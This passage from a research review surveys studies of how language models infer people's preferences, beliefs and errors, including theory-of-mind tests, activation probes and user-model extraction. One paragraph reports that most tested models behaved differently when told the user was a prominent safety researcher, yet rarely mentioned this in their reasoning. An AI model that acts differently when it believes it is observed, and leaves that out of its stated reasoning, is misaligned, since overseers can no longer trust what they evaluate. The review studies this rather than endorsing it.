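The leading general-purpose models in *BehaviorBench* also made people look too similar. Their answers varied only 53 to 70% as much as people's did. Part of this reduced variation is harmless, because the best guess about someone whose behaviour is uncertain lies near the average, so a set of such guesses will always vary less than the people themselves. But a model that used its guesses to represent the whole population would leave out many unusually careful or careless people.

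Working backwards from a player's moves is even harder. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models had to decide which of two types of opponent they faced in a repeated game. They did this fairly reliably when the types differed in a simple strategy. They did worse when the types differed in their payoffs, or what they wanted, because the models then had to work out how each type would play and compare that with the opponent's actual moves. This second task is full inverse inference, and models struggled with it even though the comparison assumed opponents who play as theory prescribes. Opponents who also made mistakes would presumably have been harder to identify.

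### Twelve Tenits or eleven Tanas

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) argue that models infer preferences from choices that contain no evidence of them. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one to one. In one version, they added that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and gave three similar examples. Someone who doesn't care which currency they get would make the same choices, because 12 Tenits are worth more than 11 Tanas.

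The models then chose between 10 units of one currency for certain and a coin toss that paid 10 units of either currency. They took the certain option more often when it was in the currency that people had supposedly chosen. The effect was about as strong as in a companion study where people chose 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, which is real evidence that they favour Tenits. Although the models were choosing for themselves, GPT-4o also explained its choices, and in every session it inferred that people favour the chosen currency, so it drew an inference about people as well as copying their behaviour.

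The mistake is less clear than Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest. Someone who chooses 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas can't value a Tana at over 9% more than a Tenit. Their closest example, 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, lowers this limit to 1.5%. The researchers also told the models that people "tend to treat" the two currencies "differently". If that is true, and people can't favour Tanas by much, then they probably favour Tenits. Human readers might well draw the same conclusion, but the researchers didn't test any.

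In the candy experiment, GPT-4o also accounted for quantity very well. It can evidently allow for the possibility that someone chose an option for its size rather than its kind, at least when the problem makes the comparison explicit.

The Tenit experiment tests how models infer preferences but not whether they see through errors, because nobody in the story makes a mistake. Yechiam and Tarabeih studied something closer to an error, loss aversion, which is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. They showed GPT-4o the abstract of a research review that reported a weight of 1.96 for losses relative to gains. GPT-4o then gave losses a weight of 1.79 in its own choices, compared with 1.09 without an abstract. When the abstract came from a review that reported a weight of 1.07, GPT-4o gave losses a weight of 1.04.

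GPT-4o thus showed a tendency that the researchers present as a bias, but it may have been following their instruction to answer using only the information provided. The result also doesn't show whether GPT-4o would recognise loss aversion in a user who turns down a good investment.

### Training on human experiments

Training on examples of human choices can improve a model that overestimates people's rationality. Liu and colleagues note that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz fine-tuned a language model on the same collection of gambles in 2023, and that it then captured people's choices about as well as machine-learning models built for the purpose. In 2024, Binz and a larger team extended the approach with Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments.

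In tests by Huang and colleagues, Centaur matched the overall distribution of people's behaviour well but predicted individuals poorly. It ranked second of 20 models on the first task and 18th on the second. Its answers varied 93% as much as people's. When given a person's earlier moves in a game, it had an average error of 23.3 points, compared with 17.7 for Claude Opus 5. These tests used economic games and personality questionnaires, and Centaur may do better on experiments more like those it was trained on.

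Huang and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when they fine-tuned two other models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour. Predictions improved by 46 to 63% for the population but by only 4 to 12% for individuals. An assistant mostly needs to predict individuals, because it has to work out what one particular user wants.

Centaur's training data reflect people's errors as well as their preferences, but don't mark which choices were errors. A model could learn from the data that people often turn down a favourable bet without learning whether those people dislike risk or have misjudged the odds. The Centaur study shows that a language model can learn to predict people's choices more realistically, but doesn't test whether it can use those predictions to infer what someone wants.

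### Choosing between lives

The most favourable recent result concerns much larger decisions. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote 28 short life stories covering work, family, friendships and death. They varied details such as income and age at death, then asked Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the same choices while acting as a person. The researchers had not published the human results, so the model could not have learned them in training.

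Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person more often, about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first, so its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did.

Much of this advantage comes from consistency. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues model this by supposing that people answer at random a share *r* of the time and otherwise follow their true preference. The correlation between people's first and second answers is then (1 − *r*)². The measured correlation of 0.49 gives an *r* of 30%. For GPT-5.4, *r* was 9% with direct answers and 6% with reasoning.

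The correlation between two different people was 0.22. Under the same model, it would rise to about 0.31 if one of the two never answered at random, close to the 0.33 for GPT-5.4 when it answered directly. GPT-5.4 also tended to choose the more popular life, whereas about one person in five truly prefers the less popular one. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's true preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning, though both estimates are uncertain.

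GPT-5.4 also made trade-offs similar to people's. When it answered directly, the amounts of income it would give up for a longer life or less hardship at work were within 50% of people's. Reasoning made these figures less accurate, even though it improved its predictions of individual choices.

Abdel Haq and colleagues study preferences. They treat random error as noise to remove, and they acknowledge that their study cannot distinguish a systematic bias from a true preference. In a limited sense, GPT-5.4 does filter out people's noise, since it reproduces what most of them want without their inconsistency. But it does this for Americans in general. Telling it a respondent's age, gender and family situation, and even their answers to eight attitude questions, made no meaningful difference.

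The data do contain one clear bias: the order of the stories affected people's choices when it should not have. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its order effect was about five times as strong as people's and ran in the opposite direction. With reasoning, the effect ran in the same direction as people's and was 1.7 times as strong. GPT-5.4 matched people's preferences much more closely than it matched this bias. To separate preferences from errors more generally, the researchers propose testing models on decisions where the best choice is known and people often rely on faulty shortcuts.

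## Theory-of-mind tests and what they leave untested

Researchers often can't tell whether a person's gamble or life choice is a mistake or reflects unusual tastes. Psychologists avoid this problem when they study theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and use them to explain or predict behaviour. Their tests use stories in which the character's error is clear. Language models now do well on many of these tests, but nearly all the characters' errors are false beliefs, and people can also go wrong in other ways when they pursue their goals.

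### The false-belief task

Wimmer and Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that other people can be wrong. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) gives a typical version. Sally puts a toy on top of a bed and leaves the room, and Anne hides the toy under the bed. The question is where Sally will look first when she comes back. The correct answer is on top of the bed, because she didn't see Anne move the toy. Children under about four and a half tend to answer "under the bed", where the toy really is.

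Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023) reported in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* that GPT-4 answered nearly 80% of their theory-of-mind questions correctly, compared with 87% for people. With worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, it reached 100%. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the dispute that such results started. Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on 40 new false-belief tasks, written by a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis, and it solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to a task could cause an earlier model, GPT-3.5, to fail. In one standard task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the character could see the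 popcorn.

In 2025, Pi and colleagues re-examined Ullman's altered tasks and traced many of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world. Spelling out what a transparent bag implies removed many of these errors. *OmniToM* (2026) cites evidence of the opposite weakness, that models identify what a character can see but struggle to infer what the character therefore believes.

### Newer models and longer stories

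De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that models trained to reason before answering were consistently less sensitive to changes in the wording or the task. They wrote new tasks based on Ullman's principles, because the originals may have been in the models' training data. They attribute the result to the models finding the right answer more reliably, rather than to a new way of reasoning about minds.

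Language models still make mistakes on longer stories. Getachew and Saparov wrote a program that generates random stories about people moving between rooms. GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100% on the Sally–Anne story, but 75% and 87%, respectively, on generated stories of the same length. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the same program.

In a harder test, the models read 100 events and answered questions such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 differed by only nine percentage points, though they are two years apart. Every model did better when asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her, which has the same answer. Getachew and Saparov conclude that models track events better than they track minds. However, the easier question also identifies the relevant event, which the model must find among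 the 100 when asked about beliefs.

The errors suggest that much of the difficulty is keeping track of the story. The most common wrong answer was the room where the characters first met, and R1 often ran out of space for its reasoning before answering. An assistant faces a similar task in a long conversation, where it has to remember which changes to a document the user has seen.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

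Users need an assistant to act suitably given what they believe. This is a separate ability from stating what they believe, which users rarely ask it to do. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, discuss the difference as a gap between "functional" and "literal" theory of mind.

The gap was wide in older models. BigToM, a collection of test stories published in 2023, includes one about a barista called Noor, who fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. Depending on the question, a model must infer what Noor believes from what she saw, predict what she will do, or infer what she believes from what she does. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) lists results for several models.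 The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the character's belief is false. Each question has two options, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Belief, from what the character saw | Action, from what the character saw | Belief, from the character's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98 | 81 | 53 |
| Claude 2 | 75 | 36 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 19 | 45 |

GPT-4 almost always identified Noor's belief correctly when the story described what she had seen. When it had to infer her belief from her behaviour, it did barely better than chance. That task, shown in the last column, is the closest of the three to interpreting a request, which also requires inferring what someone thinks or wants from what they say.

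The best models of 2025 were much better at acting on beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models goals such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room. The models had to do this by moving people and objects between rooms rather than through conversation. To create a false belief, a model had to make sure the character missed a later change. Across 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to outperform the human participants. However, its results varied more than theirs when the setting changed, for instance from a hospital to a hotel.

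Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a finished story with questions about who believes what. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of achieving the goal were about an eighth of its odds of answering all the questions correctly. At that ratio, a model that passed 90% of the question versions would achieve 53% of the goals. GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions.

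A model may also have some ability to predict a person but fail to use it without a reminder. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while a program played an employer who chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points. When the prompt made it predict the employer's choice first, it earned 27.8, about the same as people did. Better predictions can't fully explain the gain, because the same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 points to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance. Players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

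### Beliefs inside the models

Zhu and colleagues looked for characters' beliefs in the activations of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. They gave it a BigToM story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". One set of probes was trained to predict whether the statement was true, and another whether the character Noor believed it. The two answers differ when Noor doesn't see the milk being swapped.

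The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Probes on many heads predicted whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. Some heads encoded both, so the model represented what a character believes separately from what it represented as true.

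Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model used this information by pushing its activations in the direction that marks a statement as false but believed by the character. They repeated the test with a second small model, DeepSeek-7B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about what the character believes. The last column counts a story only if the model got both versions right.

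| Model | Character's belief is true | Character's belief is false | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unaltered | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, altered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, unaltered | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, altered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Targeted changes to the activations made Mistral much better at telling the two versions apart, while random changes had almost no effect. DeepSeek's score for getting both versions right barely moved. The targeted changes seem to have made DeepSeek more likely to assume that characters are mistaken, without helping it recognise when they are.

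The direction that Zhu and colleagues found with questions about beliefs also affected other tasks. When Mistral had to infer a character's belief from an action, the direction raised its accuracy from 22% to 38% for false beliefs but lowered it from 91% to 73% for true beliefs.

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Probes read characters' beliefs more accurately in larger models and, especially among smaller models, in those trained further on instructions or human feedback. This is some evidence that post-training can strengthen a model's representation of people, even though Binz and colleagues found that such training makes models worse at predicting what people do.

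But the representations were fragile. Bortoletto and colleagues tried adding random tokens to the statement, adding an unrelated statement, specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story, and spelling out what the character believed at the start. None of these changes alters the right answer, but some made the character's belief harder to read from the representations. The team had already reported in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024) that the representations were sensitive even to changes that should have helped. An assistant with this weakness might judge a user's beliefs differently depending on how the user phrased a message.

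The probes for the largest model had up to 16,385 parameters, so they might have fit noise. To check, Bortoletto and colleagues trained some probes on shuffled labels, and these did no better than chance. They also reduced the activations to a small number of dimensions, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. These controls show that the activations contain information about the right answer.

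Successful probes don't show that the information in a model's activations represents a belief. In the BigToM stories, what Noor believes depends on whether she "sees" or "does not see" the swap. A probe could succeed by detecting whether that phrase fits the statement about her belief, which a model could compute without a general representation of belief. Altering the activations shows that the information affects the answer, but not how general it is. Testing that requires stories in which characters come to hold false beliefs in other ways.

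Researchers may also probe the wrong place. Suppose a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, conclude that models such as Qwen2.5 pick out the right colour only when asked about Anna or the cup, rather than storing "blue" with a label marking it as Anna's belief. A probe for that label on the stored colour would presumably find nothing, although the model answers both questions correctly.

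### Why Sally is not irrational

Sally, like the diner who walks to the closed noodle shop, acts rationally on a false belief. A model could therefore pass every test described so far by using the character's beliefs in place of its own, even while assuming that people never rush, get confused or act on a bias.

*OmniToM* has models list the beliefs in a story and label each in seven ways, including whether the belief is true, where it came from and who shares it. This is far more detailed than a single question about where Sally will look. But none of the seven labels records whether the character acts in their own interest.

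A small change to the story shows what these tests leave out. Suppose Sally watches Anne move the toy from the top of the bed to under it. Later, Sally hurries in and reaches for the top of the bed, where a book is lying. Before she reaches, an observer thinks there is a 90% chance she wants the toy and a 10% chance she wants the book. If she wants the book, she will certainly reach for the top. If the observer assumes that people go to the wrong place only 1% of the time, the probability that she wants the toy falls to 8%. If the observer knows that people in a hurry go to the old place out of habit 20% of the time, it falls only to 64%. Both observers know what Sally believes, but they disagree about what she probably wants because they expect mistakes at different rates.

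### Inferring a diner's tastes from a path

Some tests do ask models to infer what a person wants. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) had GPT-4o observe someone looking for lunch. The diner starts in a room with a view of an open Chinese restaurant, walks past a Mexican one to another room, sees from there that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The path suggests that the diner likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

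The researchers compared several ways of getting GPT-4o to draw this conclusion. In their own method, inverse planning assisted by a language model, GPT-4o does the forward prediction and a program does the inverse inference:

1. GPT-4o proposes 20 hypotheses about the diner's preferences, which all start with equal probability.
2. At each step of the path, it estimates how likely each possible move would be under each hypothesis.
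3. The program applies Bayes' rule to the move that the diner actually makes.

This method gave the right hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. When GPT-4o estimated the probabilities directly from the path, it gave the right hypothesis 1.2%, less than the 5% it started with. Asking it to reason through the same steps in a single answer raised this to 11.9%. Two general-purpose methods for making models reason and reflect gave it 3.7% and 0.3%. Both also raised the probability that the diner preferred Chinese food, which was what the diner ended up eating.

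In a second experiment with ten paths, Gelpí and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The correlation was 0.94 for GPT-4o with the full method, while no model's direct answers correlated significantly with the observer's. GPT-4o did about as well when it did the final Bayesian calculation itself, as long as it was given the separate estimates. It could apparently do each part but did not combine them unprompted. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer reasoning models may take such steps without help.

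The ideal observer assumes that the diner takes the shortest route to the best available restaurant and makes a random move only 1% of the time, so a model's agreement with it isn't evidence that the model allows for mistakes. The one puzzling diner in the first experiment reaches the Japanese restaurant, finds it open and walks back to eat Chinese food anyway. For this diner, the assisted method gave 41.8% to three hypotheses under which the diner chooses at random, has no fixed favourite or isn't picky. A change of mind or a moment of temptation would also fit the path, but the researchers treat the path only as a sign of weak or inconsistent preferences.

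In another of their examples, Alice loves Thai and Indian food but eats plain food at three meals out of four because she is ill or has little choice. The assisted method gave her true preferences a probability of 37.1%. GPT-4o's direct estimate gave them 4.7%, and gave 62.2% to hypotheses that she likes plain or comforting food. That estimate treated her choices as a guide to what she likes, as an observer of the smoker who wants to quit might do. But Alice eats plain food because of her circumstances, not because of any mistake.

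The method did less well when the person was misinformed. *MMToM-QA* (2024) is a set of questions about people searching an apartment for objects. On questions about the person's goal, GPT-4 scored 34.0% alone and 67.5% with the method, while people scored 74.0%. When the person had a false belief, GPT-4 scored 42.7% alone and 46.6% with the method, while people scored 76.7%. *MMToM-QA* also introduced its own method, which scored 68.0% on these false-belief questions. It uses a language model to predict quickly what a rational agent would do, so it too assumes that the person follows the best plan for their goal and beliefs.

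### Choosing what to teach

A teacher has to work out what a learner doesn't know and then act on it. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a teaching task that the researchers had earlier given to people. A learner moves down a network of circles, collecting the points in each circle it reaches, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's path, and may reveal one connection.

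In one example, the learner collects 2, 1 and 1 points, for a total of 4. The second circle also connects to one worth 3 points. A learner who knew about that connection would have taken it, so the learner evidently doesn't know, and revealing it raises the total to 6. An ideal teacher gives each connection *x* the value

$$U(x) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid \text{path})\,\bigl(V_{T \cup \{x\}} - V_{T}\bigr)$$

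where *T* is a set of connections that the learner might know and *V* is the best total the learner could reach with them. The first factor estimates the learner's knowledge from the path, and the second is the gain from the lesson.

Harootonian and colleagues compared each model's choices with those of this ideal teacher and several simpler ones. Some of the simpler teachers ignored the learner and revealed connections between high-scoring circles. Another considered which connections the learner must have known to take the path, but drew no conclusion from better routes the learner passed up. Most models came close to the ideal teacher, which described their choices better than the simpler teachers did. People, by contrast, divided into a group that taught well by thinking about the learner and a group that relied on simpler rules.

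People teach better when they are first asked to mark three connections that the learner probably doesn't know. When the researchers asked models to do this, the models tended to mark sensible connections, but their teaching did not reliably improve, and some models got worse. So identifying what a learner lacks and choosing what to teach seem to be partly separate abilities in models, much like stating a belief and acting on it.

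Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model might match the ideal teacher through a learned shortcut from paths to lessons, without explicitly representing what the learner knows. This matters less for the question of implicit modelling, since amortized inference is also a kind of learned shortcut. It matters more whether the shortcut still works with unfamiliar kinds of learner, which the researchers propose testing in future work.

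All the learners in the study planned perfectly with the connections they knew. The instructions told the models to assume this, so the results can't show what the models would have assumed on their own. Suppose one route offers 2 points and then nothing, while another offers 1 point and then 5. A short-sighted learner who knows every connection will still choose the 2 points. The ideal teacher would wrongly conclude that the learner doesn't know how to reach the 5, and would reveal a connection the learner already knows when the learner needs advice to look ahead.

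### The missing test

No published theory-of-mind test appears to require a language model to infer what a biased or short-sighted person wants. The closest is a second game in the study by Sohail and colleagues, a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reason to different depths about the other player. Over 40 rounds against each program, GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to the opponent's and did better than people. Teo's older Qwen models did not adapt to how a particular opponent thinks. But the opponent's goal was known, as in chess, so GPT-5 had to estimate only the behaviour type.

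Researchers already have most of what they need for a fuller test. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes simulated agents that plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again, so they sometimes get permanently stuck. Researchers could give a language model a written version of the maze puzzle from Alanqary and colleagues and ask it to name the character's likely goal after each move. Its answers would show whether it allows for bad planning, as people did.

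## What assistants infer about the person making a request

A theory-of-mind test describes what a character saw, but an assistant must infer what the user knows, believes and wants from the user's messages alone. A language model's user model is whatever it represents internally about the person it is talking to. Researchers have found user models in several chatbots, but they have mostly looked for demographics and attitudes, and hardly at all for the mistakes a person tends to make.

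### Reading a user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that an open model's activations contain information about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The same group reports similar findings for several open chatbots in *What Kind of User Are You?*. The information is encoded in linear directions, so moving the activations forward along one of them might correspond to an older user, and moving them back to a younger one.

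An assistant that infers the wrong things about a user will base its answers on those mistakes. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes a user's true attributes from the model's "revealed belief", which the researchers infer from its answers. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has evidently inferred that the user lives in Japan. The researchers trained a second language model, the decoder, to answer questions about the first model's activations. On real conversations, the decoder's guesses about gender matched the user's true gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the true gender 56% of the time.

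A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show how it models the user. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told 24 models who the user was. When the user was a prominent Anthropic researcher rather than an unknown member of the public, 22 of the models reported less confidence that they would act as they had said. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 behaved differently for the researcher but mentioned who the user was in less than 2% of their reasoning.

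### A compressed vector for beliefs about the user

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, searched three small open models for a representation of the user that they could read and change. They studied 13 user attributes. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The other eight are trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, interaction style, intent (benign or adversarial), complexity of reasoning, emotional state, preferred kind of evidence, and whether the user is seeking truth, confirmation or persuasion.

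Their method has four steps:

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The researchers record the probability it gives each option, averaged over several wordings and orders.
2. A matrix *A* compresses the model's activations at the end of the conversation, *h*, from 4,096 numbers to a vector of 128, *v* = *Ah*.
3. A second copy of the model receives a question about the user but not the conversation. A matrix *B* adds the compressed vector to the copy's activations, which become *h*′ + *Bv*.
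4. Training adjusts *A* and *B*, but not the model's weights, to bring the copy's probabilities as close as possible to the original's.

The copy isn't given the conversation, so all its information about this user comes through the 128 numbers. Probes on the compressed vector predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the user with 77% accuracy, compared with 80% for probes on the full activations and 41% for probes on random vectors. These figures measure agreement with the model's answers because the researchers don't know who the users really were.

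For the causal test, they averaged the vectors of users the model took to be male, averaged those of users it took to be female, and added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations in new conversations. They repeated this for 86 pairs of values across the 13 attributes. The table shows how often each intervention, at its most effective strength, changed the model's answer about the user to the intended one.

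| Model | Compressed vector | Raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The compressed vector has an advantage in this comparison, because training had shaped *B* to change answers to this kind of question. Still, the result shows that the vector affects what the model reports about its user. It is less clear whether the vector affects ordinary replies. Holmov and colleagues give examples, such as cheaper travel suggestions for a user the model takes to have a low income, but don't measure how often such effects occur. They did find that a model's estimate of whether a user means harm affects which requests it refuses.

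When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama, its answers about the other 12 also changed 37% of the time. Some of this is reasonable, since income and education go together in real people. But four of the attributes (trust in AI, tolerance of errors, interaction style and intent) lie along almost the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. The models seem to answer all four questions by placing users on a single scale from friendly to hostile.

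Earlier studies often stated the user's attribute in the prompt, as in "Hi! I don't have much money", followed by an unrelated task. Probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on such prompts in Llama scored 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on those and 0.72 on the explicit prompts. Part of the fall from 0.99 may reflect a change in how answers were scored, because the correct answer is the stated attribute for explicit prompts but the model's own opinion for natural ones. The natural conversations are also less natural than the name implies, since over half of the collection consists of adversarial prompts from a safety dataset. Even so, the results suggest that a probe trained on prompts like "I'm a confused beginner" may well miss confused people, who rarely say they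 are confused.

### Does any attribute describe how people err?

A behaviour type, in the sense needed here, has to help predict the mistakes a person is likely to make. The closest candidates are a stressed or frustrated emotional state, simple reasoning and confirmation-seeking. Stressed people may hurry, and people looking for confirmation may be prone to confirmation bias. Gender, continent and trust in AI don't help predict mistakes. But even the closest candidates cover many people who write accurate requests. For example, a stressed engineer may use "descending" correctly every time, and a relaxed beginner may get it wrong.

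The models' answers also depend heavily on their defaults. About 80% of a typical user vector is common to all users. The average vector describes a benign, emotionally neutral, middle-income European man, although the probes predict only "benign" with high confidence. An assistant that starts from this default may need strong evidence before it treats someone as flustered.

The same method could test whether a model uses a behaviour type to interpret requests, since changing the reasoning-complexity attribute switched Llama's answer about that attribute essentially every time. Holmov and colleagues didn't run that test, so their work shows that researchers can read and change a model's representation of the user, but not that the model uses it to allow for error.

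The blog post *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) comes closest to probing for user error. It uses 121 facts that people often get wrong, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A simulated user implies that they believe the claim, disbelieve it or are unsure. The conversation moves to other subjects for three to six turns, then returns to the claim with a neutral question. At that point, a probe on Qwen3-8B identified the user's belief with 81.7% accuracy on facts it had not seen in training, compared with 57.9% for a classifier that used only the words. A second probe correctly identified whether the claim was true 78.3% of the time. An observer could combine the two probes' outputs to tell when a user is mistaken.

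When the experimenter blocked the model's access to the user's first message, accuracy on the user's belief fell to 38–40%, close to the one in three expected from guessing. The model thus appears to look the belief up again when needed instead of keeping a running record. Altering activations failed to change the inferred belief, and the direction for "believes this" shared little across facts. If that holds in larger models, they may track individual mistakes without any general representation of a user who tends to be mistaken. However, the evidence comes from one small model and simulated conversations. Like the probes of story characters, it covers mistaken beliefs, which are only one source of error.

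### Finding goals that users leave out

Users also leave out much of what they want. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants could discover unstated preferences by asking questions. In one case, a traveller wants restaurant tips for Mumbai but doesn't say that they avoid spicy food. GPT-4o-mini learned this from its third question, which was about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regions, local dishes and festivals, and learned it from its fifth question.

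Success rates ranged from 32% to 98% across the benchmark. With three hidden preferences, all four assistants succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20 to 50% of the time on shopping. The most common failure was finding a preference and then forgetting it or applying it only in part. Letting the simulated users comment on drafts helped, raising GPT-4o-mini's success at summarising patents from 64% to 100%. The assistants were small models that are now old. The simulated users always answered truthfully and knew exactly what they wanted, so the assistants never had to question an answer.

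*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer a person's habits from behaviour instead of conversation. A model observes a simulated person doing household tasks in three episodes, then receives a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a new kitchen. It has to name which of the person's habits applies, for example washing fruit before cutting it. The table shows how often two models named the right habit with and without the three episodes.

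| Model and input | Handling and storage, with episodes | Handling and storage, without | Order of tasks, with episodes | Order of tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 63% | 32% | 52% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, text logs | 92% | 82% | 78% | 19% |

Gemini's 63% partly reflects the difficulty of interpreting visual input, since models that received written logs did much better. GPT-5.5's 92% overstates how much it learned about the person. It named 82% of the handling and storage habits without having seen the person, because most people keep perishable food in the fridge. The order in which someone does chores is a better test of whether a model has learned about an individual, because common sense rarely predicts it.

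The models also planned better when they named the habit first. When Gemini planned directly from the video, its plan for a handling or storage task differed from the correct one by 8.7 steps on average. The difference fell to 4.3 steps when Gemini stated the habit before planning, and to 0.2 when Xu and colleagues told it the habit. Like the flight-recommendation models, Gemini did not make full use of what it could infer. But the simulated people always follow their habits and never, for example, forget to wash the apple, so a model can treat whatever they do as what they want.

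In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) studied goals that go unstated because the user is mistaken. In their example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, assuming it will schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

*Do Large Language Models Implicitly Model Human Irrationality When Inferring Intent?* tested models on planning puzzles such as stacking blocks. Each model received the true starting position, the user's false belief about it, the plan the user expected and only some of the user's goals, and had to name the rest. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the models, found between 44% and 75% of the missing goals, depending on the type of puzzle. It found all of them, with no wrong additions, in only 15% to 56% of puzzles.

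None of the four models asked a question unprompted. But they were instructed to name the goals and had nobody to ask, so this is weak evidence of how assistants behave in conversation. When the researchers told models to ask questions first, Gemma-4-26B's rate of finding exactly the missing goals in the block puzzles rose from 18% to 55%. Qwen gained little in most puzzles and got slightly worse in some. Another language model answered the questions. It sometimes gave wrong information and often simply listed the goals, which left Gemma less to infer.

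This study comes closer than the other two to testing whether models allow for user error, because the user's false beliefs explain why the request is incomplete. But the model is given those beliefs instead of having to infer them, and the simulated user plans perfectly from them. A model can probably also identify many of the goals from where the user's plan ends up, without considering why the user went wrong.

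### Requests that contain mistakes

An assistant can respond well to a flawed request by estimating what this user probably got wrong, or by relying on what people who send such requests usually want. Most experiments on flawed requests can't distinguish between these approaches.

Correcting typos requires the least knowledge of the user. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies units in language models that help to correct typos. Those in the early and late layers use nearby text, while those in the middle layers use the wider context. The effects of disabling these units suggest that they help models recognise grammar and word forms in general, so correcting a typo need not involve a model of the user.

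Recognizing a false premise requires knowledge of the world. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions at five levels of insistence. For the claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, the mildest version would ask whether it does, and the strongest would demand an article with citations showing that it does. Models that reason before answering, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims overall and 37 to 70% at the most insistent level. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

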